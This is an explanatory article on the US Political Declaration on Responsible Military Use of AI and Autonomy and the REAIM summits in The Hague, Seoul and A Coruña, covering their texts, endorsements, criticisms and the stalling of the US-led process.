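# The Political Declaration on Military AI and the REAIM Summits

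## Why two sets of voluntary rules began in The Hague

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are international efforts to set voluntary rules for how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence. The United States wrote the Political Declaration. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits and opened them to companies, academics and civil society as well as states. Both efforts began at the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, where 57 states endorsed the summit's Call to Action and an American official presented the Political Declaration as a separate text. Neither text is legally binding. Later summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, while the United States collected endorsements for the Political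 Declaration and convened the endorsing states in a plenary.

Before 2023, diplomatic talks on military AI had focused almost entirely on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. That focus had lasted a decade, according to Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who traces the change in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a section of the institute's 2024 yearbook. The Hague meeting was an attempt to discuss all the other military uses of AI.

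### What military AI covers

Militaries have many other uses for AI. A footnote in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, lists communications, intelligence, logistics, planning, risk assessment, surveillance and training. Boulanin adds maintenance, personnel management, the protection of civilians, and search and rescue. Much of this is ordinary administrative software, and a program that schedules truck repairs is unlikely to worry anyone.

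In the harder cases, AI is used close to the decision to use force, but a person still formally makes that decision. Wopke Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, gave two examples before the summit, according to Rappler: AI that speeds up military decisions and AI that helps identify legitimate targets. Ukraine was already using facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting against Russia, according to Reuters (*US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*). The technology has advanced a great deal since. In 2026, Rich Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, said that current models could process satellite imagery, electronic signatures and battlefield reports at a scale beyond any human headquarters, and even suggest courses of action (Computer Weekly, *AI Summit London*).

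If such a system proposes a list of targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds' thought, it is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because a human makes the final decision. Rules for autonomous weapons would therefore not cover it, even though a mistake in the list could kill civilians just as a mistake by an autonomous weapon could.

Governments gave several reasons for wanting rules this broad, all of them dangers that can arise without a weapon that fires itself. The Dutch announcement of the summit, *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022), listed loss of human control, escalation of violence, and confusion over who is responsible. Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, warned of systems that give commanders inaccurate or invented information, and of users who do not understand a system's limits. A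 Chinese embassy spokesperson spoke of avoiding "strategic miscalculations".

Another motive was that these governments wanted the technology. Kajsa Ollongren, the Dutch defence minister, said that AI would make operations and logistics simpler and allow faster, better-informed decisions, according to the Government of the Netherlands. Stewart argued that it could help commanders avoid unintended engagements. Rules about *responsible* use therefore appealed to these governments in a way that a ban could not. The leading military powers had so far resisted any limits for fear of falling behind.

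### The older talks, and the veto inside them

Geneva already had a forum for this kind of diplomacy. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a formal group of experts. The group deals with weapons and how the law of war applies to them, so its work does not cover intelligence software or staff planning tools.

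The group also works by consensus, so any one of the Convention's 128 parties can block a decision. Boulanin's almost line-by-line account of the 2023 session shows how this affects a text. The Brazilian chair proposed describing autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further intervention. China found the wording unclear and Russia said the group had not discussed the matter enough, so the description was dropped. The chair also proposed ruling out weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and control. This was reduced to a sentence saying that states must not use weapons that are incapable of lawful use, which Boulanin seems right to call "rather tautological".

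A clear majority of states wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but the United States did not. The US State Department (2023), answering written questions from the news site Breaking Defense, said that governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve, and that negotiations begun amid that disagreement would probably fail. Supporters of a treaty started looking for an alternative to the Geneva talks. In November 2023 the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the UN General Assembly, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. The General Assembly can decide by majority, so no single state can block a decision.

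The Geneva talks continued, with the Netherlands as chair from 2024 (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). At the Convention's review conference in November 2026, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, writes that Russian objections led the parties to replace "negotiate" with "elaborate" and to remove a reference to prohibitions and restrictions (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). By the middle of the conference week, campaigners had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

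So a government that wanted rules for military AI in 2023 had a forum that covered too little of the subject and where a single state could block agreement. A voluntary text outside the Convention avoided both problems, but it would not be legally binding.

### What a state commits to when it endorses

In a non-binding political text, governments publicly state how they think states should behave. A state endorses the text by announcing its support, without ratifying it as it would a treaty. It takes on no legal duty and admits no inspectors. The State Department described the Political Declaration's contents as "non-legally binding guidelines" on best practice.

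Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, objected on the day of the launch that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and "then violate them with impunity" (*U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023)). Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, made much the same objection to the Call to Action and asked where the enforcement mechanism was (quoted by CGTN in *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023)).

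Participating states received the final text of the Call to Action very late, and the organisers counted each one as an endorser unless it actively opted out. Some of the 57 listed endorsers may therefore be on the list only because they did not object in time.

Still, texts of this kind can affect what states do, and there are at least three routes.

Voluntary rules can influence states most directly through national policy. The Call to Action invited states to write their own frameworks and strategies for military AI, and an official who wants such a policy can point to their government's endorsement of the Call. The United States said that it had already published policies on how it carries out every practice in its Declaration. But because the Declaration grew out of existing Defense Department policy, those policies are weak evidence of the Declaration's influence. A better test is whether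 other states adopt policies that they would not have written anyway.

A common vocabulary can also influence states, though more slowly. The military term "responsible AI" goes back to the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and its five ethical principles of 2020, and NATO then adopted very similar principles. A short analysis from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), credits the Hague summit with spreading the idea to a much wider group of states. A common vocabulary helps create a norm, a shared expectation of how states should behave, because governments can hardly criticise each other's conduct without agreed terms. Dorsey feared instead that the term would let states develop military AI however they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'".

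The evidence is weakest for the third route, which leads to later law. The Dutch government hoped that its summit would start an agenda that eventually led to international agreements, but the Geneva talks of May 2023 were discouraging. Some states wanted the group's report to require that autonomous weapons be reliable, explainable and traceable. The states that resisted most strongly, including the United States and Britain, had already adopted similar principles for their own forces, but they argued that the law of war contains no such requirements. Austria and Mexico answered that the purpose of the Convention was to develop that law. In 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, quoted in the South China Morning Post, thought a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now but saw broad agreement on core principles such as human control over the use of force.

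### Two texts on one stage

The summit came about because the Dutch parliament instructed the government in 2021 to take a leading part in setting global norms for military AI. Hoekstra announced the event at the UN General Assembly in September 2022, and South Korea joined as co-host. Shortly before the summit opened, he told reporters that it would not replace the Geneva talks but would cover other aspects of military AI.

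Eighty governments sent representatives, some of them ministers. Counts of total attendance range from 1,700 to 2,500, while the expert group in Geneva usually draws about 200 people, mostly officials. Unlike a typical arms control meeting, the programme included a wargame, an academic forum and a space where companies showed their products. Some civil society participants complained that the display lent legitimacy to the military use of AI.

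The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine did not attend. Russia's absence must have made agreement easier, since Russian diplomats had opposed so much of the language proposed in Geneva. But it also meant the new process started without one of the main military powers whose behaviour it would have to influence.

On 16 February the summit produced its Call to Action, a general statement of support for the responsible development and use of military AI. Press reports that day gave the number of endorsing countries as more than 60, but later accounts give 57. The United States and China both endorsed it, which was notable given how little they agreed on. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not. Some government representatives complained that a small and mainly Western group had drafted it.

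Bonnie Jenkins, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, used the same ministerial session to present the Political Declaration, a set of best practices that the United States had worked on with a few other countries. She described the American approach as "responsible speed", meaning that the US would try to benefit from AI while paying attention to safety and the law of war, and she invited any interested country to join. The Call to Action had a list of supporters from the first day, while the Declaration did not yet have any announced endorsers.

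People interpreted the relationship between the two texts differently from the start. In his closing speech at the summit (2023), Hoekstra thanked the United States and South Korea as countries that had "already responded to our call to action", the United States through its work on norms and South Korea by offering to host the next summit, and promised both full support. But the Americans had plainly drafted their text before the call was issued. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association instead traced the Declaration to the pressure that many states in Geneva were putting on the United States to accept a ban on autonomous weapons. The State Department called the Declaration "complementary to, but independent of" the Geneva talks. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), Stop Killer Robots protested that releasing both documents simultaneously at the closing ceremony had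 left participants no chance to engage seriously with either. The campaign also noted that the Declaration contained no prohibitions, whereas a proposal the United States had co-sponsored in Geneva accepted that some autonomous weapons must be banned.

China preferred to work through the United Nations, to which it had already sent two position papers on AI. Tan Jian, its ambassador to the Netherlands and the head of its delegation, told the summit that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI and that developing countries needed a stronger voice, according to SHINE's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*. Tan also opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI", which most listeners probably took as aimed at Washington. China still endorsed the Call to Action, so its preference for the UN did not, at this stage, keep it out of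 a process run by the Dutch and South Koreans.

Governments therefore left The Hague with two voluntary texts on the same subject, managed separately. This could work well if the summits drew in states that would never sign up to an American document, while the Declaration gave a smaller group something more detailed to carry out. But it seemed about as plausible that the two texts would divide the support a single text might have won, because foreign ministries with few specialists could pick one and neglect the other, or treat the choice as a vote on American leadership.

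## The US Political Declaration: its measures, its members and its suspension

For almost nine months after the launch in The Hague, the United States had no public partner for its Political Declaration. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as the draft's main failing. American officials then revised the text to attract more governments, as Palayer and Bruun explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the new version 9 November 2023 in its entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023).

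### What the final text contains

The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long. It has a preamble, ten measures, six commitments and a closing paragraph of definitions.

The Declaration's definitions are loose. AI "may be understood" as a machine's ability to do work that normally requires human intelligence, such as spotting patterns or making predictions. Autonomy is a spectrum, and involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation. Such loose definitions would cause trouble in a treaty. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) points out that definitions have held up the Geneva talks partly because governments have an interest in which of their weapons a definition would cover. The drafters could skip that argument because the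 Declaration is voluntary, and no weapon becomes illegal by fitting its definitions.

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a post on the Articles of War blog, is the nearest thing to an official commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy who helped develop the Declaration, wrote it with Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army who was not involved in developing the Declaration. They stress that the term "military AI capabilities" covers even payroll software and is not a euphemism for weapons.

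The declaration's preamble calls for military AI to be used within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and for its risks and benefits to be weighed carefully. The declaration uses "must" only for compliance with international law, which states already had to obey, and "should" for all ten measures.

Several measures concern law and leadership. Governments should make sure their armed forces adopt and carry out the declaration's measures. They should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure they use AI lawfully, and they should consider whether AI could help protect civilians. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of any system whose failure or misuse would have serious consequences. Steene and Jenks note that this oversight does not cover the use of these systems, which the drafters addressed through the measures on law, care and training.

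Under other measures, the people who develop, deploy and use a system should exercise appropriate care. Those who operate it or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking. A state's own defence personnel should be able to inspect and audit the methods, data and documentation behind a system. States should also take steps to minimise unintended bias. The drafters wrote "unintended" because an army may want some bias, such as a promotion tool that favours officers with language skills, and "minimise" because nobody can remove bias completely.

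The remaining measures deal with engineering. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use and be built for it. Militaries should test the system rigorously for that use throughout its life, and if it keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its critical safety features still work. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

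The verb changes to "will" in the six commitments. Endorsing states will implement the measures, announce their support publicly and release "appropriate information" about their implementation. They will also keep talking to each other, refine the measures or add new ones, support other suitable efforts and promote the measures to the rest of the world. The promise to release information is the closest thing in the text to a check on states' behaviour, but it has no deadline or required format, and each state can decide what is appropriate.

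### A target-recognition tool as an example

Suppose an army buys a program that scans drone video and marks vehicles that look like enemy tanks. An analyst looks at each alert and passes the convincing ones to a commander.

A good definition of this tool's use, unlike "finding targets", would specify the object (tanks of certain types), the sensor, the altitude, the light and weather, the terrain, and the person who checks the alerts. It should also indicate how many civilian vehicles are likely to be nearby, because the meaning of a test result depends on that number.

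If the program marks 99% of tanks in testing and wrongly marks 1% of civilian vehicles, then on a front line with 200 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles it would produce about 198 correct alerts and 2 false ones. Near a city with 20 tanks and 5,000 civilian vehicles, the same program, at the same rates, would produce about 20 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so roughly five in seven alerts would be for civilian vehicles. An army that had defined the program's use as "front-line areas with little civilian traffic" would have to define and test a new use before moving it to the city.

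Testing throughout the tool's life means repeating the tests when something changes, such as a new camera, the first snow or an enemy that starts using decoys. If engineers retrain the program on recent footage, they should confirm that it still warns the analyst when the image quality is too poor. The safeguard against failure could be an automatic pause when the share of rejected alerts jumps. Analysts also need training, since one who has heard only the 99% figure will probably approve too many alerts.

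The Declaration sets no acceptable error rate and does not require an independent tester. Steene and Jenks explain that testing should become more rigorous as the consequences of failure grow, which is sensible. But an army that tolerated fifty false alerts and one that tolerated two could both report that they had implemented the measure.

The measure on defined uses is also harder to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single intended function. Mallory Stewart, who opened the first meeting of endorsing states, made a related point in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). Stewart said that defining a system's task "sounds very basic", but that courts had already fined lawyers for filing ChatGPT briefs that cited invented cases. A military that gives a general-purpose model to its planning staff would have to define and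 test each use separately.

### From Pentagon policy to a shared text

Much of this comes from American rules. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from 2012, and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023, three weeks before the Hague summit. With some exceptions, it requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. Steene and Jenks cite these reviews as an example of the senior oversight the Declaration recommends. The Declaration applies to any high-consequence AI, not only to weapons, but it is much vaguer because it does not fix the stages at which oversight should happen.

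The February draft followed the American originals more closely than the final text does. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the draft's twelve practices. The final text, which AGORA reproduces, has ten because the drafters deleted a clause on human control over nuclear weapons and moved the practice on continued discussions into the commitments. They also made other, less visible changes.

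| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise care; no mention of human judgment here |
| Switching systems off | States design systems so that operators can disengage them | States adopt appropriate safeguards; disengaging is one example |
| Audits | Methods, data and documentation are auditable | The state's own defence personnel can audit them |
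| Principles | States adopt and publish principles | Armed forces adopt the Declaration's principles |
| Exports | Talks should cover exports of military AI | No mention |
| Protecting civilians | Lawful use only | Lawful use, plus considering how AI could protect civilians |
| Training | Users understand a system's limits | The same, plus resisting automation bias |

The dropped phrase about human judgment came from Directive 3000.09, so on this point the final text is weaker than the US policy it draws on. The February draft called for "deliberate steps" against unintended bias, as the Pentagon's own principle does. The final version replaced this with "proactive steps", the wording in NATO's principles.

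On balance, the revision loosened the text, although the additions on civilians and automation bias improved it. The revision also persuaded governments to begin signing, but it is mostly unknown which edits mattered to them. Only the deletion of the nuclear clause has a documented reason. Palayer and Bruun report that some states had read the clause as legitimising nuclear weapons.

### Who endorsed it, and who stayed out

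Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. The final text is dated eight days later, so these states had presumably seen the new wording in advance. Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* that 45 countries joined the United States on 13 November. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, gave the total as 47 later that month. The total had reached 54 by March 2024, and the last available count, in Palayer and Bruun, is 58 at the end of December 2024.

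Most of the growth in membership came in the first few weeks. Only four more states joined between the March meeting and the end of the year, while the Biden administration was still promoting the declaration.

More than half of the endorsers were European. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined early. So did Libya and the Dominican Republic, which CNAS took as evidence of outreach beyond America's treaty allies. China had endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague but did not join the Declaration, as Wang pointed out.

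### The plenary and its working groups

The State Department hosted the first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to the law firm Akin's note *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Of the 54 endorsers, 46 attended, and 14 countries that had not endorsed the text came as observers.

American practice dominated the agenda. Matthew Kuan Johnson of the Pentagon's digital and AI office showed delegates its Responsible AI Toolkit, online guidance and tools that help officials turn principles into checks on a particular project. Stewart called the session "really, really useful". For a small defence ministry with no AI specialists, a free toolkit may well have been more useful than the Declaration.

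The delegates then set up three working groups, each covering three of the ten measures. The remaining measure, that armed forces should adopt the principles, applies to the work of all three groups.

| Working group | Chairs | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, auditable documentation, appropriate care |
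| Oversight | Austria | Legal review, senior oversight, unintended bias |

The United States chose assurance because its officials thought they had the most to offer on the technical side. Austria was a more surprising chair, because it sponsors the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and hosted a large conference on regulating them the following month. It evidently saw no conflict between that work and its role as chair, and the Declaration states that its commitments are "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere.

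The groups were supposed to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025. Their planned work included technical exchanges, sharing good practice and developing technical standards. The endorsing states presented their efforts at a UN side event on 29 October 2024, and UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes those efforts in similar terms. No standard or guide from the groups seems to be public. They met behind closed doors, so they may have produced something useful to their members that outsiders cannot judge.

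### Objections to the content

Critics made three main complaints: that the wording is too broad, that nobody verifies compliance, and that the text limits no weapon.

The complaint about wording is easy to confirm, since "appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the ten measures. Steene and Jenks defend the word, arguing that the same measures apply to very different systems. Accounting software and missile guidance need different testing, so a fixed standard would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. This is a fair reason for flexibility, but the drafters could still have set minimum requirements for the most dangerous systems, as Directive 3000.09 does for autonomous weapons. Because they did not, an outsider can hardly ever show that a state has fallen short.

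Verification would be difficult even with tighter wording, because a state's own personnel do the auditing. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the audit measure gives no access to anyone outside the defence establishment. Michael Klare's warning that states could violate the principles with impunity therefore applies to the final version as much as to the draft.

American officials answered that the Declaration's value lay in the follow-up meetings. Madeline Mortelmans of the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that it was "not just a piece of paper", because the meetings would build states' ability to meet the standards. Stewart argued that governments needed a place to talk to each other about their difficulties. That is plausible, since few militaries would describe a failed test in front of campaigners and journalists. Steene and Jenks likewise called the text "only a first step".

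The sharpest criticism concerned autonomous weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots who called the February draft "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty on such weapons. The United States was open about not seeking prohibitions, and its fact sheet listed preserving states' ability to develop and use military AI among the Declaration's goals. But there is little evidence that the text undermined a treaty. Austria kept sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons after endorsing the Declaration, and the treaty's most determined opponents had taken their positions long before 2023.

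### What happened after January 2025

The defence of the Declaration as a first step depended on further steps, which ended with the change of administration in Washington. In February 2026, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reported that after one plenary and the creation of the working groups "the process stopped". In July 2026, Vestner and Cleobury wrote in Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* that the United States "has suspended its efforts". In a review of 2025, Bruun and colleagues list the Declaration among existing initiatives but report no activity under it.

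Neither Just Security article cites an official announcement, and none seems to have been made public. "Suspension" is therefore the analysts' term for a process whose public activity stopped, and the United States is not known to have decided to withdraw its endorsement. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn, also describes the Declaration's capacity-building work in the past tense.

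The reasons for the suspension have to be inferred from other American statements. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, warning of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over American forces. That objection does not apply to the Declaration, which the United States wrote and which has no central body. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 offers a better explanation. According to Just Security, it mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". Officials who think this way have little reason to teach other armies about responsible use, whether or not they follow the ten measures at home.

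The process was easy to stop because of how the United States had organised it. The Declaration has no secretariat, no budget and no rule about who convenes the next plenary, and the United States had supplied the host, the list of endorsers and much of the expertise. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal could have continued their working groups without the United States, since the endorsing states had promised each other to continue discussions, but there is no public sign that they did.

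## The REAIM summits: three texts and falling support

The Political Declaration's process stopped when one government stopped convening it. The REAIM summits are harder for a single government to halt because a different country has hosted each one: the Netherlands in February 2023, South Korea in September 2024 and Spain in February 2026. Over those three years, the summit texts became more practical, while the number of governments endorsing them rose slightly and then fell by about a quarter.

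### How a summit works

A host government runs each summit with co-hosts. South Korea was the only co-host in The Hague. The Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul summit, an arrangement meant to keep any one country from dominating the discussion, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

Diplomats call talks between officials "track 1" and talks between private experts "track 2". REAIM is a "1.5-track" event because ministers and officers attend alongside companies and academics. The Seoul summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

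In the months before Seoul, the organisers also held regional workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online one for Europe and North America. Manoj Harjani, who follows the summits at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, thinks the workshops were most important for letting smaller and poorer countries work out their own positions (*The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game*, RSIS, 2025).

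Each summit produces a text that governments can choose to endorse, either at the summit or later. Companies and campaigners have much less influence over the wording than their attendance suggests. *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (Teeratanabodee, 2023) points out that the Call to Action repeatedly stresses cooperation with industry and civil society, yet neither took part in drafting it. Engineers, for example, could have told the diplomats which plans were feasible.

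### From recognising problems to practical steps

REAIM's Call to Action has 25 points, and in most of them governments only recognise a problem. Seven of the first sixteen begin with "We recognise". In point 3 the endorsers admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will bring. In point 8 they note that armies risk falling behind their rivals if they adopt AI too slowly, and causing accidental harm if they adopt it before enough testing. Their firmest promise, in point 6, is to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. In point 19 they invite states to write national frameworks, strategies and principles.

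Teeratanabodee found this too loose, because logistics software and autonomous weapons need different rules and nobody can track progress on an invitation. One proposed remedy was for each supporting government to write a national plan and report on it at the second summit.

The governments that met in Seoul did not adopt that idea, but they narrowed the subject. REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) has 20 clauses in three parts, on international security, implementation and future governance. Clause 4 names the uses that deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Clause 3 lists dangers such as an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. The endorsers acknowledge in clause 9 that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". Clause 5 adds a sentence on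 human control over nuclear weapons.

Clause 11 encourages states to develop procedures for legal review, which the Call had not mentioned. The idea comes from Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to RSIS, this is difficult for AI because few countries have the capacity to carry out such reviews, the Protocol sets out no method for them, and AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a distinct object, such as a missile, that lawyers can examine. A program that ranks possible targets for a commander does not fire a weapon itself, so a ministry would first have to decide whether it counts as a means or method of warfare.

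RSIS also singles out data governance as an important part of the Blueprint, but the Call had already gone further. Under point 10 of the Call, states should establish controls on data protection and quality "from the early design phase onwards". In clause 17 of the Blueprint, governments only acknowledge that they need "further discussions" about such controls.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in Seoul that "now we are getting more towards action". This was true of the subjects covered, but much less true of the commitments. Clause 10 lists measures including rigorous testing, national oversight and training programmes, but commits the endorsers only to discussing them. RSIS complained that the Blueprint came with no guidance on implementation, no resources and no supporting institution.

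REAIM's Pathways to Action, the third text, was an attempt to fill part of that gap. In paragraph 7, the endorsers say they are convinced that it is time to put the earlier principles into operation. Nine of the 28 paragraphs (13 to 21) contain steps for national governments.

For example, a country might apply these steps to a program that marks enemy tanks in drone video. Analysts and commanders train with the program before anyone uses it in operations (paragraph 13). Staff assess the legal, humanitarian and operational risks, and repeat the assessment when the enemy changes its methods (14). The ministry builds testing into its procurement process and links the program to the uses for which it has passed tests (15). Lawyers review the program (16). Engineers protect its data against poisoning, in which an enemy slips doctored images into the training set so that the program overlooks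 certain vehicles (17). The army keeps audit trails and has a way to report incidents, so that after a mistaken strike investigators can reconstruct what happened (18 and 20). A national contact, perhaps a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", coordinates this work across government (21).

Paragraph 12 covers cases where an officer approves a machine's list of targets after a few seconds' thought. It states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends partly on training and fatigue. This is more realistic than simply demanding a human in the loop, although it sets no minimum review time or limit on workload. Paragraph 11 adds that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and even mentions artificial superintelligence.

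The other recommendations concern relations between states and with industry. Governments could share their methods of legal review, run table-top exercises together, visit each other's facilities and consider crisis-communication arrangements (23). They should also make their defence industries aware of all three REAIM texts (26).

| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
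|---|---|---|---|
| National policy | Invitation to write frameworks (point 19) | Importance of strategies, standards and, as appropriate, legislation (clause 8) | A national focal point (paragraph 21) |
| Legal review | None | Encouragement to develop procedures (11) | Conduct reviews (16) |
| Testing | Warning about adoption without enough testing (8) | Further discussion of testing protocols (10) | Testing in procurement, tied to defined uses (15) |
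| Data | Controls from the design phase (10) | Further discussion of controls (17) | Protection against poisoning and tampering (17) |
| Training | Users understand systems and their limits (13) | Users can also explain and trace outputs (9) | Familiarisation before operational use (13) |

The language of Pathways is still soft. The words "we invite" introduce all its recommendations, and governments need only "consider" risk assessments and share information where this is consistent with national security. A state could endorse the text and do very little. But Pathways is a real improvement on the first two texts in that outsiders can more easily check what states have done. They can find out whether a defence ministry has appointed a responsible AI officer, but could hardly check whether it had "recognised" a problem.

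### The Global Commission

Some of this thinking came from the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), an expert body that the Dutch government announced at the Hague summit. It had 17 commissioners and a chair, Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) lists the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng among the members, as well as lawyers and security scholars. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies served as the secretariat.

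The Commission published *Responsible by Design* on 24 September 2025, after 18 months of work. According to GC REAIM's summary, the report's central idea is that developers should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and into the institutions that use it. Adding it later is often impractical. For instance, if a targeting program does not record what it showed the operator, an accountability policy written after a mistaken strike cannot recover that evidence. When the report was presented at the UN, the organization's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, drew attention to its red lines, which include a ban on AI that selects and engages targets autonomously, according to UNODA's account, also titled *Responsible by Design* (2025).

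In paragraph 4 of Pathways, governments "take note" of the report. Harjani and Mei Ching Liu compared the two documents in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) and found that two of the Commission's five core recommendations had reached the text:

- States should base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law (paragraphs 8 to 10).
- States should adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life (paragraphs 12, 15 and 19 to 21).

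The other three recommendations were a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to spread knowledge. Harjani and Liu were not surprised that these failed. Nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals, and new institutions cost money. The two successful recommendations let each government act domestically at its own pace.

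The verdict on the expert network may be slightly harsh, because paragraph 24 promotes regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which could do some of the same work without a central body. It is unclear whether anyone will pay for them.

### Who endorsed the texts, and who stopped

The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023), which is the best authority, has 57 first endorsers, including Palestine and China. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) gave the number as 60, and some later press reports wrongly put China among the states that had never endorsed a REAIM text.

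| Summit | Governments present | Endorsers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 80 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 61 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

The A Coruña declaration gained endorsers slowly after the summit. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported 35 on the closing day. Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has 45. Comparisons that use only the closing-day figure therefore exaggerate the fall in support.

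China took part in the ministerial discussion in Seoul but declined to endorse the Blueprint. About 30 of the governments present did the same, including India and Israel. *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024) relies largely on observers to explain China's decision. Some suspected that China wanted to integrate AI into its forces as fast as possible, and that American restrictions on advanced chips had made it wary of any framework that might slow it down. China also had its own Global Initiative for AI Governance, which its delegates promoted in Seoul, and it preferred to work through the UN.

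These reasons do not fully explain the refusal, because most of them already applied when China endorsed the Call. In The Hague, its ambassador had described the UN as the "main channel", and the main American chip controls dated from 2022. Only the Global Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, was new. The Blueprint was no more binding than the Call, and in clause 12 its endorsers stress that work on responsible AI need not hamper military research. But the content had changed. Clause 6, for example, calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors". China, already subject to chip controls, might have read that as support for more of them, but there is no evidence that this clause decided the matter.

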